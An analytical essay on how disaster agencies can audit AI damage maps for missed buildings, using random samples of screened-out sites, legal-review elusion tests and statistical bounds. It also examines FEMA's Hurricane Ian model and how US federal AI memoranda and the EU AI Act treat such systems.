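Moving a site up the list should require less evidence than taking it off. An agency could let any field team reopen a site but require a ground inspection, or evidence as strong as INSARAG requires for its clearance mark, before anyone records the site as clear. The agency should also compare the reasons for overrides with what the teams find. If teams sent out on local knowledge keep finding damage in one district, the detection rate recorded for that district is probably too high, and its deferred sites should move up the list.

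## Checking a random sample of the sites the system screened out

To learn how often its map misses damage, an agency has to check a random sample of the buildings the system screened out. Lawyers have faced the same problem for years, because they use software to screen out some of a company's documents without reading them.

### The elusion test in legal document review

In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests, known as responsive documents. A large company may have millions of documents to check. In technology-assisted review, software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and shows them the remaining ones that seem most likely to be responsive. When few responsive documents are turning up, the lawyers stop and leave the rest unread.

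People are bad at judging when to stop searching. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced searchers had found 20% of the relevant documents when they stopped, believing they had found 75%.

An elusion test checks the decision to stop reviewing documents by counting the relevant ones in a random sample of those left unread. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which is also called the false omission rate. Relativity, which sells review software, recommends running the test once reviewers seem to have run out of relevant documents, because it measures what they would miss by stopping.

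A January 2018 court order in the American case *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) sets out a fuller protocol with samples from three groups.

| Group of documents | Random sample |
|---|---|
| The review identified them as responsive | 500 |
| A human reviewer rejected them | 500 |
| The software excluded them from human review | 2,000 |

An expert judges all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from, much as a damage auditor should work without seeing the AI label. The party then scales each result up to the size of its group and estimates recall:

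recall = responsive documents found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected by people + left unread)

Under the order, an estimate of 70 to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. If the samples show that many important documents remain, the review continues and the parties repeat the validation as needed.

A party in a lawsuit that reviewed its documents without software also has to validate its review, using 2,500 of the documents its reviewers rejected. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators who want to validate software but not manual work. The same argument applies to damage maps drawn by experts, which also leave some buildings unmarked.

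### What a sample of the discards leaves out

Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough to sample the unread documents, or whether the documents reviewers accepted and rejected must be sampled too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the consultant Douglas Forrest, gives an invented example. Reviewers accept 250,000 documents as responsive and reject 750,000, and 4 million remain unread. A sample shows that 2% of the unread documents, or 80,000, are responsive, which suggests a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the other two groups show that 10% of the accepted documents are not responsive and 40% of the rejected ones are, which lowers recall to 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

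Real reviews have produced similar gaps. O'Halloran's team had ten barristers review documents from an Irish lawsuit with two competing tools. The team concluded that the elusion test, which the maker of one tool recommended, gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates of recall. In the widest gap that ACEDS lists from this study, the estimate was 91% by the elusion test and 55% from samples of all the groups. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which Forrest also cites, recall was 100% by the elusion test and 64% by a blind sample of the whole collection. The sample contained no responsive documents from the software's discards, but human reviewers had wrongly rejected responsive documents that the software had shown them.

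These critics have interests in the dispute. Two of O'Halloran's co-authors developed the tool that did better in the study, and Forrest has advised plaintiffs in the Uber and insulin-pricing cases. He reports that the courts in those cases required samples from all three groups, though the insulin judge was reluctant to impose a method on the defendant and ruled on what she called a limited record. The critics' interests don't change the arithmetic. An elusion test fairly measures what the software discarded, but it is a poor measure of the whole review.

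Disaster agencies can make the same mistake if people review the flags before teams go out. Suppose image reviewers in the example town wrongly dismiss 60 of the 600 correct flags. Sensitivity drops from 60% to 54%, but a sample of the 8,950 buildings that the software screened out would show no change. To detect the drop, the agency also needs to sample the dismissed flags.

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) defends reviews with moderate recall by arguing that, once a reasonably large set of documents has been handed over, the missed ones are unlikely to contain important information that isn't in those already found. This reasoning relies on overlap between documents, since ten emails may record the same decision. It doesn't carry over to houses, because finding one collapsed house doesn't help the people in another. It does apply to some decisions about areas, such as which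 district needs a field hospital, where a sample of the damage is enough.

### Why visits to flagged buildings cannot reveal the misses

If teams visit only flagged buildings, they learn the system's precision but not its sensitivity. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983. Doctors are more likely to confirm a diagnosis in patients who test positive, so the test appears to miss fewer cases than it does. Machine-learning researchers use the term selective labels, from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would skip trial only if the judge grants bail.

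A few extra visits can make the bias worse if the agency does not choose them at random. Suppose teams visit the 1,050 flagged buildings in the example town and 20 screened-out buildings whose owners phoned to report damage, and all 20 turn out to be damaged. The agency knows of 620 damaged buildings, of which the system flagged 600, so sensitivity appears to be 97% when it is 60%. Scaling up from those 20 buildings would be no better, because it would imply that all 8,950 screened-out buildings were damaged.

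*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no calculation on the flagged items alone can usefully limit how many were missed. Visits to flagged buildings would give the same results whether all the screened-out buildings were intact or all were damaged, so the only upper limit such a method can guarantee is the total number of screened-out buildings. An engineer could get a lower figure by assuming more, for instance that damage follows the strength of the shaking, but the figure would be only as good as the assumption, and testing the assumption also requires visits to screened-out buildings.

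### What 300 checks can show

Suppose the agency chooses 300 of the 8,950 screened-out buildings at random, and inspectors find that 13 are damaged.

false omission rate ≈ 13 ÷ 300 = 4.3%

95% confidence interval ≈ 4.3% ± 1.96 × √(0.043 × 0.957 ÷ 300), or about 2.0% to 6.6%

Multiplying by 8,950 gives between 180 and 590 missed buildings, with a best estimate of about 390. Because the teams have already found 600 damaged buildings among the flagged ones, the agency can now estimate sensitivity:

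sensitivity ≈ 600 ÷ (600 + missed buildings)

The result is between 50% and 77%, with a best estimate of 61%. This range is wide, but before the audit the agency could not have ruled out 10% or 99%.

The interval formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable when inspectors find only a few damaged buildings. An exact calculation gives a false omission rate of 2.3% to 7.3% and a sensitivity of 48% to 74%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that the errors in single best estimates are most serious when the group is large and relevant items are rare. Screened-out buildings usually fit that description, so an agency should publish the interval as well as the 61% estimate.

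If none of the 300 buildings is damaged, the misses could still be numerous. The 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

or about 90 buildings. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of checks. With 600 damaged buildings already found, 90 misses would mean a sensitivity of 87%, so the clean sample would be very good news.

The same clean sample is much weaker evidence after a mild disaster. If only 100 buildings were damaged, the teams would find 60 of them among the flagged buildings. The sample would still be compatible with up to 94 misses, so sensitivity could be as low as 39%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a small number of missed items can still be a large share of all the relevant ones.

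Ruling out even a few misses takes far more visits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten damaged buildings remain, inspectors would have to check about 2,300 buildings and find none damaged. A better plan might need far fewer visits, but by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, any audit with the same error limit that correctly passes a town without misses 95% of the time has to check about 800 screened-out buildings on average. An agency can therefore use an audit to estimate how well its screening works, but not to certify that nobody is left.

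Some lawyers settled on a standard sample size instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of two percentage points. That sample is large enough for the worst case, in which half the discarded documents are relevant. If only about 4.5% are relevant, some 410 checks give the same margin. But for 8,950 buildings, a margin of two percentage points is 179 buildings in either direction. It makes more sense to start from the number of missed buildings the agency could tolerate and work back to the sample size.

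### Spending a small audit budget

A town has few clinics, so a simple random sample includes few of them. An agency can instead divide the screened-out buildings into groups, check a larger share of buildings in the groups where misses are more likely or more harmful, and weight the results by the size of each group. Here is one way to allocate the same 300 checks, with invented results.

| Screened-out buildings | Number | Checked | Found damaged | Estimated misses |
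|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, schools and shelters | 50 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak building types, scores just below the threshold, poor images | 1,900 | 150 | 18 | 228 |
| All others | 7,000 | 100 | 2 | 140 |
| Total | 8,950 | 300 | 23 | 371 |

In the middle group, 18 of the 150 sampled buildings (12%) were misses, which gives an estimate of 228 misses among the group's 1,900 buildings. Dividing the total of 23 misses by the 300 buildings sampled, without weighting by group, would give a false omission rate of 7.7% and an estimate of 690 misses. Both figures would be too high because the sample contains a disproportionate number of buildings from the higher-risk groups.

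This design's interval for the total runs from about 160 to 580, which is no narrower than the simple sample's, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 7,000 other buildings. Two finds in 100 checks there are consistent with anything from about 20 misses to nearly 500. An agency that mainly wants the town-wide figure should move some of the checks to that group.

The agency finds 23 damaged buildings instead of 13 and learns the condition of every clinic. It also learns that checking the whole middle group would take about eight visits for each damaged building found, compared with 22 for the screened-out buildings as a whole. It can therefore lower the threshold for that group alone.

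Every group needs some checks, however safe it looks. In Rolling Fork, the buildings that the workflow missed all scored zero, so an audit of only the scores near the threshold would have found none of them. Buildings without an outline have no score and can't enter a sample drawn from the building list. The Broiler Chicken order has the same gap, because it depends on the parties having already collected the right documents. An agency can reach buildings missing from its list by picking some random points on the map and checking whatever stands there.

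### When the misses exceed the limit

An audit changes little unless the agency decides beforehand what result would make it act. Suppose it sets a limit of 2% for the false omission rate, the point at which a visit is worthwhile if it would avoid a loss 50 times its cost. With 300 checks, it could apply this rule:

| Damaged buildings found | Conclusion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The rate is below 2% | Keep the threshold |
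| 2 to 10 | The sample cannot settle the question | Keep the unvisited buildings "deferred" and run a second audit planned in advance |
| 11 or more | The rate is above 2% | Lower the threshold or suspend screening |

Each firm conclusion has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. In the example, the 13 damaged buildings are enough to require action. The lower threshold considered earlier would find 800 of the 1,000 damaged buildings. The other 200 would make up 2.5% of the 7,850 buildings screened out. That is still over the limit, so the agency would have to lower the threshold further or suspend screening.

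While screening is suspended, teams can still use the map to visit flagged buildings first, but nobody may close a case or skip a street because the system flagged nothing there.

The agency needs a plan for inspecting images by hand in case the system fails the audit. *Now you see it, Now you don't* warns that if a damage assessment system fails where people expected to rely on it, staff may have to switch to manual inspection at short notice, which would delay decisions and strain everyone involved. Deciding before the storm who would do this work, and which districts they would start with, makes a failed audit less disruptive and gives managers less reason to explain it away.

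#### Repeating the test until it passes

A manager might lower the threshold, draw a new sample, and repeat until a sample contains no damaged buildings. Lewis and colleagues describe the same habit in legal review, where teams test the documents they discarded, go back to work if they find anything relevant, and test again. Each new test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose that 1% of screened-out buildings are damaged and changing the threshold doesn't alter that rate. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no damaged buildings, so the chance that at least one of five samples contains none is 90%.

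The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted error among them. For a single test, 299 clean checks show that the rate is below 1%. With ten planned tests, each test needs 528 clean checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that buildings used to choose a new threshold or retrain the model can't also be used to show that the change worked. The agency has to test the revised system on a fresh sample.

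#### Choosing the threshold from a sample of damaged buildings

Lewis and colleagues offer a way to avoid repeated tests. Their rule is for documents, but it should also work for buildings because both are ranked in a list. Inspectors visit buildings chosen at random from the whole town, flagged or not, until they have found 22 damaged ones. The agency then lowers the threshold until the system flags 21 of the 22. The agency can then be 95% confident that the system flags at least 80% of all the damaged buildings.

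In a town where 10% of buildings are damaged, this takes about 220 visits. Finding 50 damaged buildings would take about 500 visits, but the system would then have to flag only 45 of them, or 90% instead of 95%. The threshold can then stay higher, so teams make fewer wasted trips. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample lowered the maximum total cost for this reason in most of their document searches. In a small town, though, the extra inspections could outnumber the wasted trips they prevent.

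The method can also show that no threshold is useful. For example, if a quarter of the damaged buildings score zero, the system can flag 80% of the damaged ones only by flagging every building in town.

### Taking teams away from known victims

The main objection to random visits is that people are waiting in buildings the agency already believes are damaged. If a team visits 40 buildings a day, 300 checks take seven and a half team-days. The same number of visits to flagged buildings would find about 171 damaged ones instead of 13. While people may still be alive under rubble, few commanders would divert teams to random checks, and they would be right to refuse.

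A much smaller audit can catch a serious failure early. One team can check 60 buildings in a day and a half. If 20% of the screened-out buildings are damaged, inspectors should find about 12 in the sample, and if they find none, the rate is probably below 5%. The rest of the audit can wait until the teams have worked through most of the flagged buildings. By then it takes little time from more useful work, because at a false omission rate of 4.5%, visits to screened-out buildings are worthwhile in their own right.

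Teams can save travel by checking ten neighbouring buildings at each stop, but they learn less from each one because damage clusters. A standard formula gives the number of independent checks that such a sample is worth:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of buildings checked, m is the number at each stop and ρ measures how alike neighbouring buildings are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, checking 300 buildings in groups of ten gives about as much information as checking 107 chosen independently. Teams should also avoid choosing stops just because they are on the way to flagged buildings, since those streets probably have more damage than the rest of the town.

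#### Checks by phone, drone or volunteer

Most checks don't need a rescue team. A phone call takes a few minutes, and a resident can describe cracked walls or a flooded room that overhead images don't show. But residents may have fled or lost their phone signal, and some may play down damage because they fear having to leave, or exaggerate it in the hope of aid.

Unanswered calls can affect a damage estimate more than wrong answers do. Suppose staff phone 300 households, 240 answer and ten of those report damage. If none of the 60 households that did not answer has damage, the damaged share is 3.3%. If all 60 do, it is 23%. Inspectors should visit those 60 households, confirm the ten reports and check perhaps 40 of the 230 homes whose residents reported no damage, which takes 110 visits instead of 300. If one of the 40 turns out to be damaged, the agency should assume that the calls missed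 about six damaged homes among the 230.

Drones can cover streets quickly, but they can't reveal damage inside a building, and neither can the image-based checks that Robinson and colleagues report from Jamaica. Local volunteers can look at walls from the street and talk to neighbours, but they may avoid unsafe or unfamiliar areas. They also need a list of randomly chosen addresses, because otherwise they will tend to report on the streets they know.

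An agency can correct for a check's errors if it knows roughly how common they are. If a check that detects 70% of damaged buildings finds damage at 13 of 300, the true rate is closer to 4.3% ÷ 0.7, or 6.2%, which means the system missed about 550 damaged buildings instead of 390. False reports inflate the count. If 1% of the people in intact homes report damage, they account for about three of the 13. The agency can measure both kinds of error by fully inspecting a small random sample of the buildings it has already checked.

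### Setting the threshold before the disaster

An audit takes days, but someone has to choose a threshold as soon as the first map is ready. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing it from past cases in which people know the truth. For each past case and each possible threshold t, an analyst calculates the loss, which is the share of real damage that the model would have missed. With n past cases and a target miss rate α, the analyst picks the highest threshold that satisfies

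(sum of the n losses at t + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the model misses everything in the new case. With a target of 10%, the average loss can be at most 5.5% across 20 past cases, or 8.2% across 50. With fewer than nine cases, no threshold satisfies the formula.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) states the guarantee for image models as an expected miss rate no higher than the target. The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, which is useful to an agency that bought its model from a vendor. But it covers only the average miss rate, which would be 10% for a system that finds everything in nine towns and nothing in the tenth.

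The guarantee also requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, which means roughly that the new case is like another random draw from the same pool. Disasters often break this condition. Suppose the past cases come from hurricanes, in which a torn roof typically scores 0.6, and the analyst sets the threshold at 0.4. The next disaster is an earthquake. Many houses collapse onto their ground floors with their roofs in one piece, so they score only 0.1. The system screens them out, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

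There seems to be no published test of this method on building damage. The nearest work concerns other hazards. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of camera-based fire alarms and cites an earlier use of conformal risk control to predict the spread of wildfires. In the most relevant test, *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) used radar images of ten floods. For each flood, they trained the model and set its threshold on other floods, with a target miss rate of 10%.

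The method did not meet its target in Somalia, where the average miss rate was 17%, or in Nigeria, where it was 20%, though Nigeria had only four images. For the other eight floods, the formula gave a threshold of zero, so the maps marked every pixel as flooded. They missed no flooding, but they covered 4 to 22 times the area actually under water. An agency following a damage map like that would have to visit every building.

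These two failures have different causes. The Somali and Nigerian results show that a threshold set on past floods can miss too much in a new one. The eight maps were useless because the model was too weak for such a strict target, so the formula had already produced a threshold of zero before it was applied to the new flood. The study tested one model on one dataset, whose labels count permanent rivers and lakes as flooded, so a model that assesses buildings could do better or worse.

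Nisfer and colleagues also tried resetting the threshold with labelled images from the new flood, which resembles using an audit to correct a damage map. They counted a trial as a success if the map met the target with a threshold above zero. This happened in under 1% of trials on average with ten local images and in 8% with 20, though the set of floods was partly different. With 50 images, it happened in 24 of 30 trials in Paraguay but never in India or the United States. Changing the threshold can't make a model recognise flooding it confuses with dry land, or building damage it confuses with an intact roof.

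An agency could still use conformal risk control to choose its first threshold, as long as it sets limits on both the miss rate and the number of flagged buildings. Once inspectors have checked a random sample from the new disaster, the agency should rely on that sample instead.

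## FEMA's damage assessments and the rules on human oversight

After a disaster, an agency short of inspectors might not check any of the sites that AI screened out unless a rule requires it. The US emergency agency FEMA has used a model to remove more than nine in ten structures from human review. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), must follow federal rules on AI. The European Union's own rules cover AI that sets priorities for emergency services.

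### A million structures after Hurricane Ian

FEMA aims to understand the full extent of a disaster's impact within 72 hours, using a system it calls Geospatial Damage Assessments, according to its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*. Such assessments used to combine flood-depth models with people examining pictures. *Geospatial Damage Assessments* (2021), by Dewberry, an engineering firm that produces such assessments, reports that one analyst could assess 100 buildings an hour.

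The newer system uses aerial and satellite pictures, building characteristics, wind speeds and the hurricane's path, according to *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, an entry in an OECD catalogue. The OECD does not vet these entries, and this one doesn't explain how the system combines the data. Wind and building data could help identify damage that isn't visible from above, if the system gives them enough weight.

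The building outlines come from a dataset called USA Structures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Deep learning underlies geographic dataset used in hurricane response* reports that it contains more than 125 million structures. It covers only structures larger than 400 square feet (37 square metres), according to GovCIO Media's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA’s Disaster Response*. Many travel trailers are smaller than that, so a trailer that a family lives in may have no outline for the system to assess.

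ExecutiveGov's *Smart Borders, Smarter Defense* relays DHS's account of the damage assessment after Hurricane Ian hit Florida on 28 September 2022. A model trained on pictures of earlier disasters sorted the structures in aerial pictures into damaged and undamaged. Analysts then checked those it had labelled as destroyed or as having minor or major damage. DHS credits the model with cutting the structures needing human review from over one million to 77,000, and the time from weeks to days.

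Dewberry's rate makes the saving in time plausible. Suppose 50 analysts each work eight hours a day:

| | Reviewing every structure | Reviewing flagged structures |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | over 1,000,000 | 77,000 |
| Analyst-hours at 100 structures an hour | over 10,000 | 770 |
| Days for 50 analysts | at least 25 | about 2 |

The model therefore screened out at least 923,000 structures. FEMA's *Hurricane Ian* (2023) reports 56,000 remote assessments, which identified 24,000 homes with visible damage. It doesn't mention the 77,000, and the two counts may cover different dates or types of building.

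### From damage map to payment

FEMA used the results to speed up the disaster declaration and to assess the storm's overall impact. GovCIO Media adds that FEMA uses such imagery to decide which communities need help first.

FEMA carried out 5,627 inspections by computer mapping, without a visit, and these led directly to $78.3 million in payments to residents, or about $13,900 per inspection. Thomas McCool, who coordinated the federal response, told a congressional subcommittee that AI, crowdsourcing and detailed pictures had got this money to residents much faster than traditional methods would have (McCool (2023), in *Weathering the Storm*). The number of inspections was equal to about 1.5% of the 383,081 households that FEMA had approved for assistance by March 2023.

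This is a fairly safe way to use a map that misses damage, because flagged households get money sooner and the others can still apply. Nothing in FEMA's account suggests that the agency rejected anyone because the model had found no damage. Misses do more harm when FEMA uses the map to choose which communities to help first, because a community with many missed homes looks less urgent than it is.

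FEMA does not appear to have published a miss rate for the 923,000 structures that the model removed from review. If 0.1% of them were damaged, the model missed about 920 buildings. If 1% were, it missed about 9,200, which would affect many families even though the percentage is small.

The remote assessments identified 24,000 visibly damaged homes. McCool put the number of damaged homes and businesses at over 50,000, and by March 2023 property owners had filed 46,400 claims with the national flood insurance programme. These totals count different things, so the gaps between them do not show how many damaged homes the assessments missed. A miss rate would be useful because Ian flooded large areas, and a house with a metre of water in it can look normal from the air.

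FEMA could use its existing records to find the minimum number of damaged structures that the model missed. It could match the addresses of households that received housing aid to the structures that the model screened out, and count those where an inspector had confirmed damage. FEMA staff also visited 354,615 homes after Ian to help survivors, and may have noted damage there. The count would leave out damaged homes whose occupants never applied for aid and were never visited, so the true number of misses would be higher.

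### The "principal basis" test

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum safeguards for two classes of AI. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) reproduces the definitions. AI is "safety-impacting" if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect people's safety. It is "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person that significantly affects, for example, their access to critical government services.

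Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the safeguards in place, obtain an extension or stop using the system. In *AI at DHS* (2024), Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, counted 158 active uses of AI, of which 39 affected safety or rights. Twenty-nine of the 39 were already in operation. Of these, 24 complied and five received extensions of up to a year. None of the five belonged to FEMA, and Hysen issued no waivers. The department's inventory page gives slightly different totals.

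Agencies across the federal government reported 227 such uses among more than 1,700 AI use cases, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024). The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that by 16 December, two weeks after the deadline, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

Potomac Officers Club's *New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Join DHS Use Case Inventory* reports that FEMA's machine-learning damage assessments were already in the DHS inventory. The 2024 summary page counts ten FEMA uses but doesn't describe them, and Hysen doesn't say in his account how the damage assessments were classified. He explains how he decided doubtful cases, though, and his reasoning shows how a system like FEMA's could end up without the safeguards.

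Hysen ruled that 27 uses did not meet the definitions, although they fell into categories that the memorandum presumed to affect safety or rights. One was software that detects people near the border from surveillance towers. Agents review every alert before anyone acts, so Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. He would have decided otherwise if alerts had sent agents out automatically.

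FEMA's analysts also reviewed the structures that the model flagged, so the same reasoning would exclude the flags. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 923,000 structures that the model screened out, because its output was the reason no analyst reviewed them. The difference between flagged and screened-out cases didn't matter much for the towers, since a person whom the software overlooks faces no enforcement action, but a family whose house the model misses may go without help.

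DHS could argue that leaving a structure out of an image review isn't a decision about any person, because the residents can still apply for aid. That argument is good when the map only speeds up payments, but poor in the first days after a disaster, when people trapped under rubble can't apply.

A Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water is a closer parallel than the towers, and DHS classed it as high-impact in its inventory. If such a tool misses someone, a crew may search somewhere else. A damage map that directs search teams can do the same kind of harm. The January 2026 inventory wrongly listed the Coast Guard tool as a pilot, though it had been operational since September 2024. DHS has since retired the tool, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

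### What high-impact status requires

Memorandum M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and merged the two classes into one, "high-impact". It kept the principal-basis test. The 2025 DHS inventory accordingly has three labels, which the *Glossary* of an independent guide lists as "high-impact", "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" and "not high-impact". An agency using high-impact AI has to:

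- test the system before use and assess its impact
- monitor it for harmful effects
- train its operators
- provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer people a consistent way to appeal
- take feedback from users

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations. Pilot programs limited in scale and duration are exempt, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

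The deadline was 3 April 2026, after which agencies were to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. DHS had more than 50 high-impact uses. It did not publish its updated inventory until July, with most of the missing information about safeguards filled in. FedScoop mentions no waivers or extensions in this update, and no changes to FEMA's entries.

The update also moved some systems out of the high-impact class. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its published information on safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" once DHS decides that a system is less risky. An earlier FedScoop report on the January version found that DHS appeared to use the "determined not high-impact" label heavily.

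The label determines whether the safeguards are compulsory for damage maps. If DHS decides that a map is low-impact because analysts review the structures it flags, the memorandum won't require FEMA to test how many damaged structures the map doesn't flag.

### When a damage map is high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended to dispatch emergency first responders or to set priorities in dispatching them. The classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, so the same damage map can count as high-risk under one intended use but not under another.

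| Use of the map | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A fire service ranks streets for its search teams | High-risk, because the map sets priorities in dispatch |
| A public authority decides who is eligible for essential aid | High-risk, under a separate entry on public benefits |
| A planner estimates the tonnage of debris | Not on the list |
| A fire service ranks streets with a map sold for estimating debris | High-risk, and the fire service takes on the provider's duties |

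Some cases are unclear. Engineers who inspect cracked houses a week after an earthquake may not count as first responders, although people may be living in those houses.

A provider can also claim that a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and it must meet one of four conditions. One condition is that the system only performs a preparatory task for a later assessment. The Act's preamble gives examples such as indexing files and translating documents, where the output has very little effect on that assessment.

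A map might qualify for the exemption if it puts pictures in order for an analyst who will examine all of them, but probably not if it removes 92% of structures from review, because it then determines which structures are assessed. Calling the map "preparatory" or a "prioritisation aid" doesn't change that if the fire service sends nobody to the unflagged streets. No court appears to have ruled on this. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons.

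Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, monitor its operation, and interpret, disregard or override its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent misses.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. As of early October 2026, the duties for the uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

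### A screened-out house under both sets of rules

If the authorities accept that a damage map is high-impact or high-risk, both sets of rules apply in full. But neither requires anyone to inspect in person a house that the map screens out, even if its ground floor has partly collapsed.

| | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone check the house? | No | No |
| Must anyone measure misses? | Testing and monitoring are compulsory, but not a check of screened-out sites | The provider must state the system's accuracy and monitor it in use, but need not check screened-out sites |
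| Must anyone tell the residents? | No separate duty to notify them | Only if the map helps to make a decision about them, which is arguable here |

The duties to test and monitor come closest to catching damage that the AI screened out. An agency could meet them well by checking a random sample of screened-out sites, but it could also report just its precision on flagged buildings, or its overall accuracy, and say that it had monitored the system. As the example town showed, a map can be over 90% accurate and still miss 40% of the damage.

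The overseer's right to override the system helps little here, because nothing on the screen gives them a reason to do so. The EU rule that providers must report serious incidents has the same weakness, because a provider can report a death only after someone has connected it to the map.

People also need to know there is something to appeal. FEMA can send a letter to a household whose application it rejects, but a household that nobody visited gets no letter and may not know that a map exists. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions that specifically concerned them. That duty isn't among the minimum practices in M-25-21, though it probably wouldn't have covered a house that never came up for review.

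Both sets of rules deal more fully with harm from action than with harm from inaction. For instance, the EU Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This requirement protects people the system wrongly identifies, but it has no equivalent for buildings that a system wrongly leaves out.

An agency that wanted to catch misses could still find support in the rules. The EU Act requires providers to look for gaps in their data, which should reveal informal settlements that lack building outlines. The Act also requires public bodies to identify the groups a high-risk system could harm before first using it. In 2024, DHS officials reviewing a score for immigration cases found that nobody had tested it enough for bias, and Hysen's team made the agency compare the scores with what people later did. FEMA could similarly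 compare its labels with inspectors' findings.

### The cost of heavier duties

The case against adding to these rules is serious. The American Flood Coalition's *AI can make disaster response faster* calls for a rapid expansion of AI damage assessment, so that aid goes first to the people who need it most rather than those who can complete the paperwork fastest. If an agency had to switch off its model in hurricane season because an impact assessment was late, the 50 analysts would need 25 days for work that now takes two. Damaged homes near the end of their queue would wait for weeks and would not be counted as misses under any AI rule.

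Testing before use is especially hard for a platform like HASTE, which has no finished model until after the disaster. A long test then would use up the hours the model is supposed to save. An agency could instead test the whole procedure on past disasters, then check a small sample of the model's output when a new one happens.

European law already makes some allowance for emergencies. In most cases, providers of the systems in Annex III must assess their own compliance, but civil protection authorities can start using a system before that assessment is complete if there is an imminent threat to life, as long as they request authorisation without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they have to stop using it and discard the results.

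Much of the remaining work can happen between storms. When Hysen excluded the border towers from the safeguards in December 2024, he still told the agency to meet them by 1 February, less than seven weeks later. The deadline suggests that he did not expect the work to take long for a system already in use, though it does not prove that the agency finished on time.

Checking for misses would also add little time to the review that FEMA's analysts already do. At Dewberry's rate, they could examine pictures of 3,000 randomly chosen screened-out structures in about 30 hours, compared with 770 hours for the flagged ones. Inspectors would still have to visit some of the 3,000 to find damage that pictures don't show.

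The incentives that heavier duties create may do more harm than the hours they take. If high-impact status brings a long list of obligations and the label below it brings almost none, officials have a reason to decide that analysts' review of the flags is enough to avoid that status. A lighter duty on every damage map, whatever its label, would weaken that incentive. It could require the agency to publish how many structures the map screened out, how many of those were then checked by a person, and how many of the checked structures were damaged.
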